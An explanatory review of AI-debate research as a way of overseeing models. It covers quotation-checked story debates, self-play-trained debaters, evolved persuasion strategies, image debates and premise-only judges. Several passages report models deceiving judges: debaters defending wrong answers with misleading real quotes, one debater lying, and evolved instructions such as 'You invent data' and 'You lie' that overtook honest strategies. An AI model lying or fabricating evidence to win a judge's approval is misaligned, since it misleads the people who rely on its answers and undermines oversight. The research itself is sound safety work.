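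5. The judge reads the speech with these labels, under instructions to trust only verified quotations. In later rounds the debaters see the labels too.

The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* includes a transcript of a debate about a story in which a character called Blote wants a time machine, and a man called Dan directs him to a building in a flying "carrier". The question is whether Dan has brought him to a time machine factory or a prison. The correct answer is the prison.

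If the debater for the factory had invented a sign over the gate reading "Time Machine Works", the program would have searched for those words, failed to find them and marked the quotation as unverified. Instead, the debater quoted Blote exclaiming on arrival that "this must be the assembly area". The program verified the quotation because those words are in the story, but they show only what Blote mistakenly thought. The debater also quoted Dan telling Blote that a firm called "Time, Incorporated" both made and sold the machines. The program verified that too, although the opposing debater pointed out that Dan was only pretending there was such a factory.

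The check also hurt the side that was right. The debater for the prison quoted the passage in which Dan says "This is where they do time" and the carrier passes through a barred door. The program marked this quotation as unverified. A single wrong word is enough to cause this, and the Anthropic update acknowledges that its strict search treated harmless slips like fabrications. A judge who followed the instructions would have discounted the best evidence for the prison and trusted two misleading lines for the factory.

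A verified label shows the judge that the quoted words are in the story. The judge still has to rely on the debaters for who says them, whether the speaker is lying or mistaken, and what happens on the next page. An opponent can quote the surrounding lines if there is room and the program accepts the quotation.

Khan and colleagues tested how much quotations matter by having GPT-4-Turbo debate before a model judge using only arguments, only quotations, or both. The judge was least accurate with only arguments, because the side defending the wrong answer could lie more easily, and most accurate with only quotations. Letting debaters explain their quotations therefore helped the wrong side more than the right one, which fits the 2022 finding that snippets helped people but arguments did not. The researchers kept the arguments because people find such debates more natural to read. They did not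 test unchecked quotations separately, so the experiment does not show how much of the quotations' benefit comes from checking them. Model judges also sometimes believed unverified quotations despite their instructions.

### Debates between models

The 2023 study did not get this result with model debaters, but Khan and colleagues did. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo argued for three rounds, with up to 150 words per speech, and a consultant could use twice as many words. In the main test, 21 people gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. They were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after a consultancy. On a separate set of 24 questions, with no transcript, they were right 60% of the time. Model judges were right 76% of the time with debate, 54% with consultancy and 48% with no help.

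A model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%. To express how much of that loss debate made up for, the researchers used the formula

share of the gap recovered = (accuracy with debate − accuracy with no help) ÷ (accuracy with the story − accuracy with no help)

and put the share at about 60%. The gain depended on hiding the story, since debate mostly failed to help when judge and debaters had the same information.

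The debaters were better than those of 2023 partly because the researchers selected their speeches. A debater wrote 16 versions of each speech. Another model, which had not seen the story either, estimated how likely each version was to convince a judge, and only the version it rated highest went into the debate. This selection made judges more accurate in a tournament among 20 variants of four models, although it rewards persuasion without regard to truth and could easily have made them less accurate. The more persuasive a debater was, the more accurate the judge became when two copies of that debater argued against each other. Persuasive debaters improved more on the correct side than on the incorrect side.

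The trend was the opposite for consultants. Selecting them for persuasiveness helped them most when they defended wrong answers, and judge accuracy fell. The results probably differed because, with an opponent present, the most convincing speeches were the ones with the best evidence. Stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotations. But these models had also been trained in ways that favour honesty, and Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether the result would hold for models inclined to deceive.

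Selecting speeches leaves the model itself unchanged. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) went further in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They started with Llama 3 8B, a fairly small open model, and taught it the format from the human and GPT-4 transcripts of the earlier studies. It then debated copies of itself. Whenever the side in training had to speak, it wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued from each of them to the end. A speech's reward, *r*, was the judge's final confidence in that side, averaged over the endings that followed from the speech. The researchers turned the two rewards into a target for how strongly the model should prefer the first speech:

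target preference = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−7(*r*₁ − *r*₂)))

If one speech led to an average confidence of 0.7 and the other to 0.5, the target was an 80% preference for the first, and training adjusted the model towards that target. Neither the debaters nor the rewards used the correct answers. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that the researchers had fine-tuned on earlier human verdicts, and it did not change during training.

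On 433 hard questions, training raised the debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, a small gain but very unlikely to be due to chance. In an earlier attempt, described in the Anthropic update, debaters based on Claude 2 grew stronger with training, but this had no clear effect on the judge's accuracy.

### What the opponent adds

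Arnesen and colleagues also tried to find out why debate beats consultancy. Averaged over all stages of training, a judge who heard one consultant was right 68% of the time. When the judge scored a separate consultant for each answer and the researchers combined the two scores, accuracy rose to 72%. When the judge read both consultants' speeches in one transcript, though neither consultant had seen the other's, accuracy reached 75%. Full debate, in which the two sides could reply to each other, reached 77%.

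Hearing a case for both answers therefore accounts for most of the nine-point advantage, and replies account for at most two points. Some of those two points may come from training instead, because the debaters had practised against an opponent and the consultants had not. Judges were just as accurate when each side gave one speech, with no chance to reply, as when each gave two. Khan and colleagues similarly found that model judges did best after one or two rounds and gained nothing from more.

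In these experiments, the opponent helped mainly by presenting its own evidence, and its attacks made little difference. This counts against the argument that hiding the story exposes false premises to attack, although the debaters may just have been bad at attacking. In one transcript published by Arnesen and colleagues, the debaters disagree about why a family is travelling. One says the family wants to make money and quotes the grandfather boasting of the hundred million dollars he once made. The quotation is real but doesn't explain the trip. The other debater points out the misreading, but then repeats the same few words of a quotation over and over. The first debater replies that its opponent has misread a quotation too, and a judge who hasn't read the story can't tell which complaint is fair.

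The main results with hidden stories are these:

| Study | Who argued | Who judged | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | About 50%* | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | About 50%* | 80% | 78% |
| Anthropic update | Claude 2, trained | Claude 2, trained | 67% | Not tested | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
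| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, trained | GPT-4-Turbo, fine-tuned | Not reported | 68% | 77% |

*Based on the judges' own estimates before the debate.

The rows differ in questions and judges as well as debaters, so comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows. The gain from debate is measured against the "no help" column. In the Anthropic update, a model that saw only the question and the two answers was right 67% of the time, so debate added about 11 points, compared with 28 for the model judges of Khan and colleagues. A model may be able to spot some wrong answers from their wording. It may also have read the stories during its original training, a risk that Michael and colleagues raise because the texts are freely available online.

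### Why the judges still chose wrongly

Two of the research teams read through the sessions in which people had picked the wrong answer and labelled the causes. A session could have several. The figures below are percentages of wrong verdicts, with similar labels from the two studies placed together:

| Cause | Debates, Michael | Debates, Khan | Consultancies, Michael | Consultancies, Khan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
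| Correct side used its evidence badly | 46 | 67 | 20 | 13 |
| Correct side did not answer its opponent | 21 | 26 | 0 | – |
| Judge overlooked a clear argument or key evidence | 38 | 25 | 20 | 11 |
| Judge relied on a false intuition | 29 | 5 | 24 | 3 |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25 | – | 8 | – |
| Judge could not get key evidence out of the consultant | – | – | 52 | 74 |

The figures from Michael and colleagues rest on only about 25 wrong verdicts of each kind, so 4% is a single case.

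The last row shows how an opponent helps the judge. A consultant defending a wrong answer could quote lines that seemed to support it, avoid the lines that refuted it, and deflect the judge's questions. In a debate, the opponent can quote the lines that refute the wrong answer, even if the judge doesn't know they exist.

A judge who has not read the story depends on the opposing debater to find the lines that refute a false argument. Khan and colleagues report that the story often contained a line that clearly proved the correct answer or refuted a false claim, but the debater on the correct side failed to quote it. Sometimes that debater repeated an old quotation instead. In 26% of the wrong debate verdicts, short quotations could hardly have shown the correct answer, and in 14% the answer required large inferences beyond the text. A character's motive, for example, may become clear only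 over the whole story. On such questions, a debater who can quote one neat but misleading line has an advantage.

Stopping too early is an easier mistake to fix. In a quarter of the debates that judges got wrong in the 2023 study, the judge decided after the opening speeches, before either side could answer the other. In another 8%, the judge changed sides and stopped immediately, so nobody could challenge the argument that had changed the judge's mind. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring one more round in both situations. Debates with a fixed number of rounds, like those of Khan and colleagues, prevent the first mistake but may still end just after the judge changes sides.

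In 8% of the debates that judges got wrong in the 2023 study, the debater for the correct answer said something false and the opponent exposed it. Some of these errors were misreadings of the story, but at least one debater lied, thinking it would help. Judges tended to vote against anyone they caught in an obvious lie. This habit is sensible when only the wrong side lies, but here it led them to the wrong answer.

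Michael and colleagues are hopeful because many of these mistakes should become rarer as debaters improve, but they acknowledge that better debaters will also be better at defending wrong answers. The error tables cannot show which effect will be larger, because a deceptive strategy that nobody thought of is much harder to spot than a quotation that an honest debater should have used.

Judges' confidence partly predicts whether they are right. In Khan and colleagues' non-interactive debates, people were at least 75% confident in 65% of their verdicts, and 94% of those verdicts were right. Pooling several people's verdicts on the same question, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%. High confidence was less reliable in the 2023 study, where judges who were at least 95% sure after a debate between people were right 88% of the time.

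### Evolving strategies for persuasion or for truth

Selecting for persuasion made judges more accurate in 2024, but nobody had compared it directly with selecting for truth. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, using hard questions from the same dataset and a judge who could not see the story. They evolved the written instructions for how a debater should argue, without changing the model's weights.

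The researchers began with 35 instructions in seven families. The "rationality" family included an instruction to use logical deduction, and the "deception" family included "You invent data" and "You lie". In each generation, they tested the instructions against each other in debates, dropped the lower-rated half of each family, and had a model write new variations on the survivors. In one family of deliberately bad strategies, they kept the worst instead. They repeated this for 20 generations, with Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes.

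In the persuasion version, an instruction earned a higher rating when the debater using it won, whichever answer that debater defended. In the truth version, the two debaters' instructions shared a rating, which rose when the judge picked the correct answer. For the truth version, the researchers also evolved instructions in pairs and asked the model that wrote the variations for more truthful debates. These differences may have contributed to the results, though Reedi and colleagues describe the objective as the only change.

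The main measure was the generalisation gap, the judge's accuracy on the questions used during evolution minus its accuracy on new ones. A large positive gap means the strategies suited the old questions and didn't carry over to the new ones. Persuasion had the lower gap in 10 of 12 combinations of model size and number of questions. In the most striking case, the gap was −2.27 points for persuasion and 11.67 for truth, a difference of nearly 14 points. But that comparison used three questions for evolution and three for testing, so one odd question could have produced much of the difference. With 100 questions for each, the two methods were never much more than 3 points apart, and truth did better for the middle-sized model.

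A strategy can also have a low gap and low accuracy, since one that does equally badly on old and new questions has a gap of zero. However, Reedi and colleagues report that persuasion often matched or beat truth on new questions. In one run, an instruction's persuasion rating also correlated strongly (0.89) with the judge's accuracy. This agrees with the 2024 tournament results, although including a family of deliberately bad strategies probably inflated the correlation.

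The results for the deceptive strategies are more worrying. In a run with the smallest model and 100 questions, the rationality family led for most of the 20 generations, but deception overtook it in the last two. In another example, the deceptive instructions grew from a few words into long directions to claim unmatched expertise and overwhelming expert agreement. Such claims have nothing to do with what happens in a story. Reedi and colleagues warn against optimising for persuasion alone, because it can reward deception.

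Their debates also lacked the quotation check that Khan and colleagues considered essential. The published instructions neither require debaters to tag quotations nor tell the judge which ones to trust. The judge only has to say which point of view "seems right", and an invented quotation would look the same to this judge as a real one. Checking quotations might have kept the deceptive strategies from taking the lead, but finding out would require running the same contest with and without the check.

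## Debates about a picture the judge cannot see

In a debate about a story, a program can check a quotation by searching the text for it. A claim that the car on the left of a photograph is grey is harder to check. How far the judge can trust such a claim depends on how the debaters convey the image. They can reveal real pieces of it, describe it in words, or point to the part that supports their claim.

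### A few pixels of a handwritten digit

Irving and colleagues revealed real pieces in their 2018 trial, when language models were still too weak to debate in words. Their images came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that they had trained to recognise a digit from a few random pixels, and it did not change during the debates. Each game had four steps:

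1. Both debaters see the digit, but the judge does not.
2. The honest debater announces the correct digit, and the dishonest one announces a wrong digit of its choice.
3. They take turns revealing one pixel each, always from the pen strokes, until the judge has four or six.
4. The judge gives each of the ten digits a score, and the debater whose digit scores higher wins.

Neither debater could show the judge a false pixel. Both were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before each move and could consult the judge during the search. The setup also favoured the liar, which played a separate game for each of the nine wrong digits and was counted as the winner if it won any of them.

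The honest debater won 85.2% of the time with four pixels and 88.9% with six. When the pixels were random, the judge recognised the digit 48.2% of the time with four and 59.4% with six. The debate and random-pixel results are not quite comparable, because the judge had to pick one digit out of ten in the random test, while only the two announced digits counted in the debate.

In a second version of the game, which gives a fairer comparison, the liar announced nothing and won whenever the judge's top guess among all ten digits was wrong. The honest debater then won 59.7% of the time with four pixels and 74.4% with six. Letting the debaters choose the pixels therefore added about 11 to 15 points, and making the liar commit to a single lie added another 14 to 26. If the digit is a 4 and the liar has announced a 9, the honest debater only has to find pixels that tell a 4 from a 9. If the liar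 has announced nothing, the honest debater has to rule out all nine wrong digits.

The lies that worked were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9, and a 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8. Irving and colleagues blame the rule that debaters could reveal only pen strokes. The pixels the judge saw were genuine, but an honest debater could not refute a false 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 would have ink.

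### Four cells out of thirty-six

The 2018 trial compared debate only with random pixels, so it could not show whether the opponent mattered. A 2026 rework added a consultant, who names an answer and picks all the evidence alone. The rework used handwritten digits, pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR10). Each set also had a "whitened" version, with simple statistical differences between the classes removed, such as one class being brighter on average. The researchers divided each image into 36 cells and let the judge see four.

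In the debates, the first debater named a class, such as "coat", and then each debater revealed two cells. The opponent chose its cells to lower the judge's score for that class. Both debaters played perfectly by searching every possible game. The consultant and the first debater each named whichever class they could get the judge to score highest, whether or not it was correct.

The main measure was how often that class was correct, since it is the answer a user would receive. The table gives percentages for a judge trained beforehand on random cells, with debates in which each side revealed both its cells in one turn:

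| Images | Judge, random cells | Judge, most helpful cells | Consultant's answer | First debater's answer | Judge averaged over all cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 60.6 | 99.2 | 90.4 | 95.3 | 93.5 |
| Digits, whitened | 58.0 | 99.7 | 72.0 | 93.0 | 94.7 |
| Clothing | 66.7 | 90.5 | 72.6 | 79.5 | 79.4 |
| Clothing, whitened | 55.6 | 96.8 | 50.6 | 73.3 | 72.5 |
| Photographs | 39.3 | 70.2 | 40.9 | 47.8 | 49.1 |
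| Photographs, whitened | 31.0 | 67.4 | 31.5 | 40.3 | 44.4 |

The "most helpful" cells were the four that made the judge most confident in the class chosen by a stronger network that saw the whole image. Those four cells were nearly always enough for the judge to match the stronger network. On whitened clothing images, though, a judge who saw the consultant's four cells was right only 50.6% of the time, less often than with random cells, although every cell was genuine. A few of the 58,905 ways to pick four cells out of 36 happen to make the wrong class look certain, and a consultant that tries them all will find them.

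An opponent who chooses half of the cells makes this much harder. Debate beat consultancy on all six sets, by 5 to 23 points. The researchers also weakened the agents by making them choose at random among their better moves. The strongest consultant's answers were less accurate than the weakest's on every set, by 3 to 23 points, while the accuracy of debate hardly changed with the agents' strength. Khan and colleagues saw a similar pattern with stories.

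The last column of the table, which is less encouraging for debate, gives the results with no debaters, when the judge looks at every possible combination of four cells and averages its scores. This did about as well as debate, and better on three of the six sets. The opponent seems to have kept the first agent away from misleading cells without helping to find informative ones. Averaging works here because a random piece of a picture usually gives some evidence of what the picture shows. It could not so easily replace a debate about a story, because a random line from a novel rarely helps to answer a question about the plot.

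The judge in these games had learned from random cells, and it treated cells picked by a persuader as random too. The researchers then trained new judges on the cells the agents actually chose and the class the first agent had named, with the right answers as labels. Searching every possible game would have been too slow, so the agents now sampled 1,296 per image. With these judges, the consultant did as well as the debaters. On digits its answers were right 94.4% of the time, against 93.4% to 94.1% for debates under three different scoring rules. On whitened clothing images the figures were 75.5% against 75.4% to 76.2%. Debates in which the sides took turns revealing one cell at a time did worse, which the researchers could not explain. The judges had mostly learned to accept the class the agent named, unless the cells showed it was wrong. Hiding which side had revealed which cell made almost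 no difference.

How much this counts against debate depends on which judge we assume. The theory assumes a judge limited only by computing power, who would know that a persuader picked the evidence. If debate helps only when the judge doesn't allow for this, it helps for a different reason than the theory gives. But training a judge requires correct answers, which nobody has for the questions debate is meant for, and this is why Irving and colleagues kept their judge fixed. People can be warned about selective evidence but not trained on thousands of corrected examples, so a human judge may be more like the untrained network, which an opponent did protect.

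The rework also showed a problem with letting both debaters choose the same answer, as the original proposal allows. Under one scoring rule, the opponent also named a class, and each side's reward depended on the difference between the two scores. If both named the same class, the difference was zero whatever cells they revealed, so neither had a reason to reveal anything useful. A judge that could not see the named classes was right only 58.4% of the time, slightly worse than with random cells. When the opponent had to wait until all four cells were visible before naming its class, the judge's accuracy rose to 87.8%, but the accuracy of the first agent's own answers fell from 93.8% to 88.1%.

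Finally, the researchers tested the smallest possible form of argument, a signal of 0 or 1 attached to each cell. The signals' meaning could develop during training. On whitened clothing, the first debater was right 72.0% of the time with the signals and 71.6% without them. The signals mostly repeated the class the agent had already named. But one bit per cell conveys far less than language, and a network this small may be unable to use an argument. These judges also lacked information more than reasoning, and explanations should matter more to a judge who has the evidence but cannot work out what follows from it.

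### Two descriptions and no picture

In *Debating for Better Reasoning*, Adhikari and Lapata (2025) gave the judge only text. The debaters were four open models that process both images and text, each with about 7 billion parameters: Molmo-O, Molmo-D, LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL. The judge was a larger, text-only version of Qwen with 32 billion parameters, trained to reason at length.

The procedure starts without any debate:

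1. Two models each answer a question about an image.
2. If they give the same answer, nothing more happens. If they differ, each has to defend the answer it gave.
3. In the first round, each debater lists relevant observations, with details such as colour, size and position, and argues from them.
4. In the second round, each says where it disagrees with the other and replies.
5. The judge receives the question, both answers, the two speeches from each side and a general description of the image by each debater. On multiple-choice questions it may also pick an answer that neither side defended.

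Adhikari and Lapata regard the usual practice of assigning debaters their answers as role-playing, and note that it is awkward when a question has more than two possible answers. Under their rule, debates happen only where two models actually disagree, and a model's "belief" is just the answer it gave when asked. Since no debater has to lie, false premises in these debates should mostly be hallucinations, so the results are little evidence of how a text-only judge would cope with deliberate deception.

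Under its instructions, the judge lists the debate's premises and scores each from 1 to 3 for relevance, acceptability (whether it makes sense and fits the debater's other premises) and credibility. It keeps only the premises that score 3 on all three, checks them against the same debater's description of the image, and then decides.

This can expose a debater that contradicts itself, but a consistent hallucination can pass every test. A model that mistakes a bicycle for a car may do so in both its description and its speech. The credibility score rewards detail, and invented details count as much as real ones. According to the judge's instructions, debaters can use only premises they observe in the image, but no program enforces this rule.

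In one published debate, the image is a map of the United States shaded by hospital beds per million people, and the debaters have to compare New Jersey with Georgia. In the first round, one debater says that Georgia is darker and the other says that New Jersey is. In the second round, each makes the claim its opponent made in the first, while still defending its original answer. Each debater therefore misreported the map at least once. A judge reading the debate can tell that neither is reliable but cannot tell which state is darker.

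Another published verdict concerns whether a picture contains fewer grey cars than small metallic minivans. Both debaters report two grey cars. The first counts one minivan and concludes that two is less than one, but its general description of the picture mentions only clouds and sky. The second debater's two "cars" turn out to be a minivan and a tandem bicycle. The judge notices this and rejects the first debater's account, removes the bicycle from the second debater's count, and answers "no" because one car is not fewer than one minivan. The judge's reasoning is careful, but it depends entirely on the second debater having seen the vehicles correctly.

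The questions came from three benchmarks. MME asks yes-or-no questions about what an image shows, MMMU asks college-level questions in many subjects, and MathVista asks for mathematical reasoning about diagrams and charts. This table covers only the questions on which a model disagreed with another, and gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Model | Its own answer | Judge, after consultancy | Judge, after debate |
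|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0 | 59.9 | 60.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.2 | 55.3 | 58.6 |
| Molmo-D | 37.7 | 51.7 | 58.7 |
| Molmo-O | 30.7 | 46.5 | 59.3 |

The consultant also argued for its own answer. Debate beat consultancy for every model, but the margin fell from nearly 13 points for the weakest model to less than one point for the strongest. Debate's gains over the models' own answers look large partly because most of the models were weak. Debate also beat a more demanding baseline, trusting the best model, Qwen2.5-VL, whenever it disagreed with another, by 5.5 points.

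The benefit also varied by benchmark. It was considerable on MMMU, where every model did badly alone, scoring between 38% and 47%. On MME, where the models scored between 70% and 83%, pairing the weakest with the strongest made results worse under both debate and consultancy, presumably because the judge sometimes believed the weaker model.

Some of the gain may come from the judge's own knowledge rather than from the debaters. One MMMU question is how many molecules of the sweetener saccharin can be made from a given number of atoms of each element. A judge that knows saccharin's formula can work this out without the picture or the debate. To measure how much the debaters contribute, we would need to know how well the judge does with the question alone, but Adhikari and Lapata compare debate only with consultancy and with the debaters' own answers.

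They also compared how often each model convinced the judge with how often it was right. They call a model "deceptive" if it wins more often than it is right. This definition is looser than the one used here, because it would include a sincere but mistaken model. In consultancy, every model except Qwen2.5-VL was "deceptive". In debate, win rates followed accuracy fairly closely. An opponent that describes the same picture differently gives the judge a reason for doubt that a lone consultant would not.

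That protection disappears when both models make the same mistake, since no debate takes place. The published totals for MME allow a rough estimate of how often this happens. On a yes-or-no question, two models disagree exactly when one of them is wrong, so

share of questions both get wrong = (error rate of the first + error rate of the second − share on which they disagree) ÷ 2

The four models were wrong 24.8% of the time on average, and an average pair disagreed on about 28.5% of the questions. Subtracting 28.5 from twice 24.8 and halving the result gives about 10.5%, the share of questions on which both models gave the same wrong answer and the judge never heard about it. These cases account for more than two fifths of an average model's errors.

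### Training on what the judge wrote

Adhikari and Lapata then used the verdicts to train models, without using any known correct answers. A text-only model took each verdict and the two descriptions, picked out the observations that supported the judge's answer, and rewrote them as an explanation, as if by someone who could see the picture. It was instructed not to mention the debate. One explanation describes passengers on a boat, a black umbrella at the front and a blue one partly hidden beneath it, though neither the judge nor the text-only model had seen the picture.

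The researchers trained two models to produce these explanations from the image and the question. LLaVA-1.5 had not taken part in the debates, and LLaVA-OneVision had. They tested each on a benchmark left out of its training:

| Model | Explanations used in training | MMMU | MME | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | None | 33.5 | 69.1 | 33.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | From consultancy | 33.3 | 59.3 | 37.6 |
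| LLaVA-1.5 | From debate | 36.6 | 75.4 | 44.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | None | 46.4 | 74.6 | 68.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | From consultancy | 47.7 | 80.3 | 67.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | From debate | 51.1 | 82.1 | 69.4 |

Explanations from debates helped both models on all three benchmarks. Some of the gain may come from learning to reason step by step from a larger model's writing, but the better verdicts probably account for part of it too. Explanations from consultancy came from the same larger model, yet they helped much less and lowered LLaVA-1.5's score on MME by almost ten points.

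This worked surprisingly well, given that the judge was right in only about 60% of the debates and the researchers kept every debate's explanation. About 40% of the explanations therefore argued for a wrong answer, and others may have reached the right answer from something that was not in the picture. Higher benchmark scores can't show whether a model has also learned to report things it doesn't see, because they measure only the final answer. Adhikari and Lapata acknowledge that an eloquent model with a hallucinated description can mislead the judge, and they suggest giving future judges a partial view of the image.

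### Pointing at the evidence

A debater can support a claim about an image by pointing to the part it describes. *Debate with Images*, a 2026 conference paper on deception, requires debaters to support their claims with concrete visual evidence. It introduces MM-DeceptionBench, a collection of situations involving images in which a model might mislead a user even though it has understood the picture, by hiding an important fact, exaggerating what it can see or inventing details. Several agents examine the same case from opposing viewpoints. The paper reports that this helps to reveal misleading answers that a single AI judge may miss.

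Suppose a model has to write an advertisement for a flat from a photograph that shows a damp stain in one corner. It could leave out the stain, claim that the photograph proves the whole flat is dry, or mention a fireplace that isn't there. Any of these could be deception or an honest mistake. One way to tell is to ask the same model, separately from the advertising task, whether the photograph shows any damage. If it describes the stain, it can detect it, and the omission from the advertisement looks like deception. If it says the walls are clean, it has probably misread the picture. The test isn't conclusive, because a model may notice a stain when asked about damage but overlook it when writing an advertisement.

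A debate about this advertisement would be about whether it misleads, not about the flat itself. The other side can easily dismiss a vague accusation like "It hides damage", but if the accuser says "It hides the brown patch in the upper left corner", the defender has to explain what else the patch could be. A judge who can see that corner may be able to settle the dispute by looking. Otherwise, the location is one more unverified claim, though an opponent can answer it precisely.

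In 2018, Irving and colleagues built a game that shows how little the judge needs to see. Two people argue before a judge about whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog, and only they can see the photograph. They can draw rectangles, which the judge sees on a blank background, and each may reveal one pixel per debate. Alice, who is honest, draws a small rectangle and says that its centre is the cat's green eye. Bob says that it is a blade of grass in front of a dog. Alice answers that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. They continue until they disagree about the colour of one pixel, which Alice then reveals.

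Most of what Alice says in this game never needs checking. If she lied about the colour of a pixel, Bob could reveal it and win, so by not revealing his pixel he effectively admits that she is telling the truth. The debaters in Adhikari and Lapata's experiment could not show the judge any of the map, so when one said that New Jersey was darker, the other could only say that Georgia was. Letting either of them show the judge two small patches of the map would probably have settled the question. Irving and colleagues found that it was extremely hard to lie in the cat-and-dog game once people knew how to play, but they played it only informally and left a proper experiment for later.

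Pointing works best when a claim is about something in one place. A debater can show that a photograph contains a stain by pointing to one patch, but would need the whole photograph to show that it contains none. Counting has the same difficulty. A debater can point to two grey cars, but the judge will learn of a third only if the opponent points to it. A real patch can also mislead, as the consultant's cells did on whitened clothing. A brown mark may look like damp in close-up when the full picture shows that it is the shadow of a lamp.

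## Judges told to rule only on the stated premises

Besides withholding a story or picture, a designer can instruct a judge to decide only from the debaters' arguments and ignore its own knowledge and opinions. A designer can do this even when there is no source material to hide, as in a debate about free will. The aim is again to make debaters state their premises so that an opponent can attack them.

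### Scoring a challenge and a reply

*Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026) describes CHAL, a debate system for questions that have no agreed answer and on which any position could in principle lose to a better argument. Each debater argues from an assigned philosophical outlook, such as empiricism, and writes its position as a numbered list of definitions, assumptions, evidence and claims. Every claim must name the items it depends on and have a strength between 0 and 1 that doesn't exceed the strength of its weakest support.

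A round then has four steps:

1. Each debater challenges particular items on the other's list.
2. The other debater refutes each challenge, concedes it or defers it.
3. The judge, whom Giovannelli and Kent call the "adjudicator", sets out both arguments as premises and conclusions, looks for flaws and scores them.
4. The debaters revise their lists. A debater that failed to answer a challenge has to weaken its position, and one that answered well gains a little strength.

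The judge writes no arguments, has no position to defend, and does not see the descriptions of the debaters' outlooks. Giovannelli and Kent want its verdicts to depend on the arguments, not on who makes them.

For each exchange, the judge gives both sides a mark from 0 to 1 for logic and another for ethics. The system combines them using weights *w*_L and *w*_E, which add up to 1:

score = *w*_L × logic + *w*_E × ethics

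If *C* is the challenger's score, *D* the defender's and *τ* a threshold, the verdict is

- "critique valid" if *C* − *D* ≥ *τ*
- "rebuttal valid" if *D* − *C* ≥ *τ*
- "unresolved" otherwise.

The published verdicts use a threshold of 0.15. In one of them, a debater with a supernaturalist outlook claims that our experience of deliberating indicates that free will exists. The empiricist objects that the feeling of having been able to choose otherwise could be a cognitive bias. The supernaturalist replies that people can consciously veto an action their brain has already begun to prepare. The judge gives the challenger 0.9 for logic and 0.5 for ethics, and the defender 0.3 and 0.8. With equal weights,

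*C* = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70

*D* = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.55

The gap is exactly 0.15, so the critique is valid.

The defender's low mark for logic shows how strict the rule is. The evidence about vetoes was already on the supernaturalist's list, but not as something the disputed claim depended on. The judge therefore treated it as a late repair, which counts as a concession under the judge's instructions. The judge also found that the evidence did not show that introspection is reliable.

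The same four marks can produce different results depending on the weights. If logic has weight *w* and ethics has weight 1 − *w*, the gap in this exchange is 0.6*w* − 0.3(1 − *w*), or 0.9*w* − 0.3. The challenger wins only if logic has at least half the weight, and the defender wins if ethics has at least five sixths of it. Between those weights, the exchange is unresolved.

### The same debate under three judges

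Giovannelli and Kent tested this by running debates on whether free will exists, with OpenAI's o4-mini as both debaters and the judge. They ran ten debates of five rounds for each of three judges, and every debate started from the same two positions. The ethical standard was Kantian ethics, which stresses duty and respect for people as autonomous agents. A debater won if it had the higher average score over its exchanges, about 50 per debate.

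| Judge's criteria | Empiricist's wins | Supernaturalist's wins | Critique valid (%) | Rebuttal valid (%) | Unresolved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic only | 8 | 2 | 58.6 | 33.5 | 7.8 |
| Logic and ethics equally | 10 | 0 | 63.7 | 24.5 | 11.8 |
| Ethics only | 2 | 9 | 13.5 | 13.3 | 73.2 |

(The wins in the last row add up to 11, presumably because of a tie.)

Giovannelli and Kent conclude that the judge's values are the main influence on a debate's outcome. In one exchange under equal weights, the judge accepted that the empiricist had answered the objection, but still ruled against the empiricist because denying free will undermines autonomy. The ethics-only result is less decisive than it looks from the number of wins, since most of those exchanges had no ethical content and the judge left them unresolved.

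In another test with equal weights, the researchers added a third debater, who treated first-person experience as a source of knowledge. The empiricist still won nine debates out of ten, and each debater's final position varied less from one debate to the next.

These results show that a judge can stick to the stated arguments and still be far from neutral. They can't show whether the judge is accurate, because the question being debated has no agreed answer. Giovannelli and Kent also didn't test a judge that knew the debaters' outlooks or had its own position, so the case for those two restrictions is based on argument, not experiment.

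The restrictions may also have been weaker than they sound. Some published rulings refer to "the Empiricist" and "Agent-Supernaturalist", which suggests that the judge knew the debaters' labels, unless someone added the names afterwards. The judge also had opinions, even though it had no position to defend. It ruled that the existence of a soul has a very low prior probability (how likely something is before considering the evidence). Its standard of logic required it to consider prior probabilities, but the challenger had cited only a lack of evidence and the burden of proof. Giovannelli and Kent acknowledge that instructions can't remove the values a model learned in training.

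The ethics-only judge also contradicted itself. In two debates, the empiricist raised almost the same objection to the premise that moral responsibility implies free will, and the supernaturalist gave almost the same reply. The judge scored them 0.3 to 0.8 in one debate and 0.8 to 0.3 in the other. Giovannelli and Kent attribute this to a real tension within Kantian ethics. The reversal could also be random variation, which they could check by giving the judge the same exchange many times.

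### Deciding from the debate text alone

The judge instructions in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) state the rule more directly. The study is mainly about overconfidence. Ten models debated policy questions in pairs, and on average they put their own chance of winning at 73% after their opening speeches and 83% by the end. Six model judges also read each of the 60 debates between different models.

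These judges had to decide "solely on the arguments made within the debate text", without adding arguments, evidence or outside knowledge. They could consider an unstated assumption only if the debaters' arguments clearly and necessarily implied it. They had to ignore style and could not call a debate unresolved.

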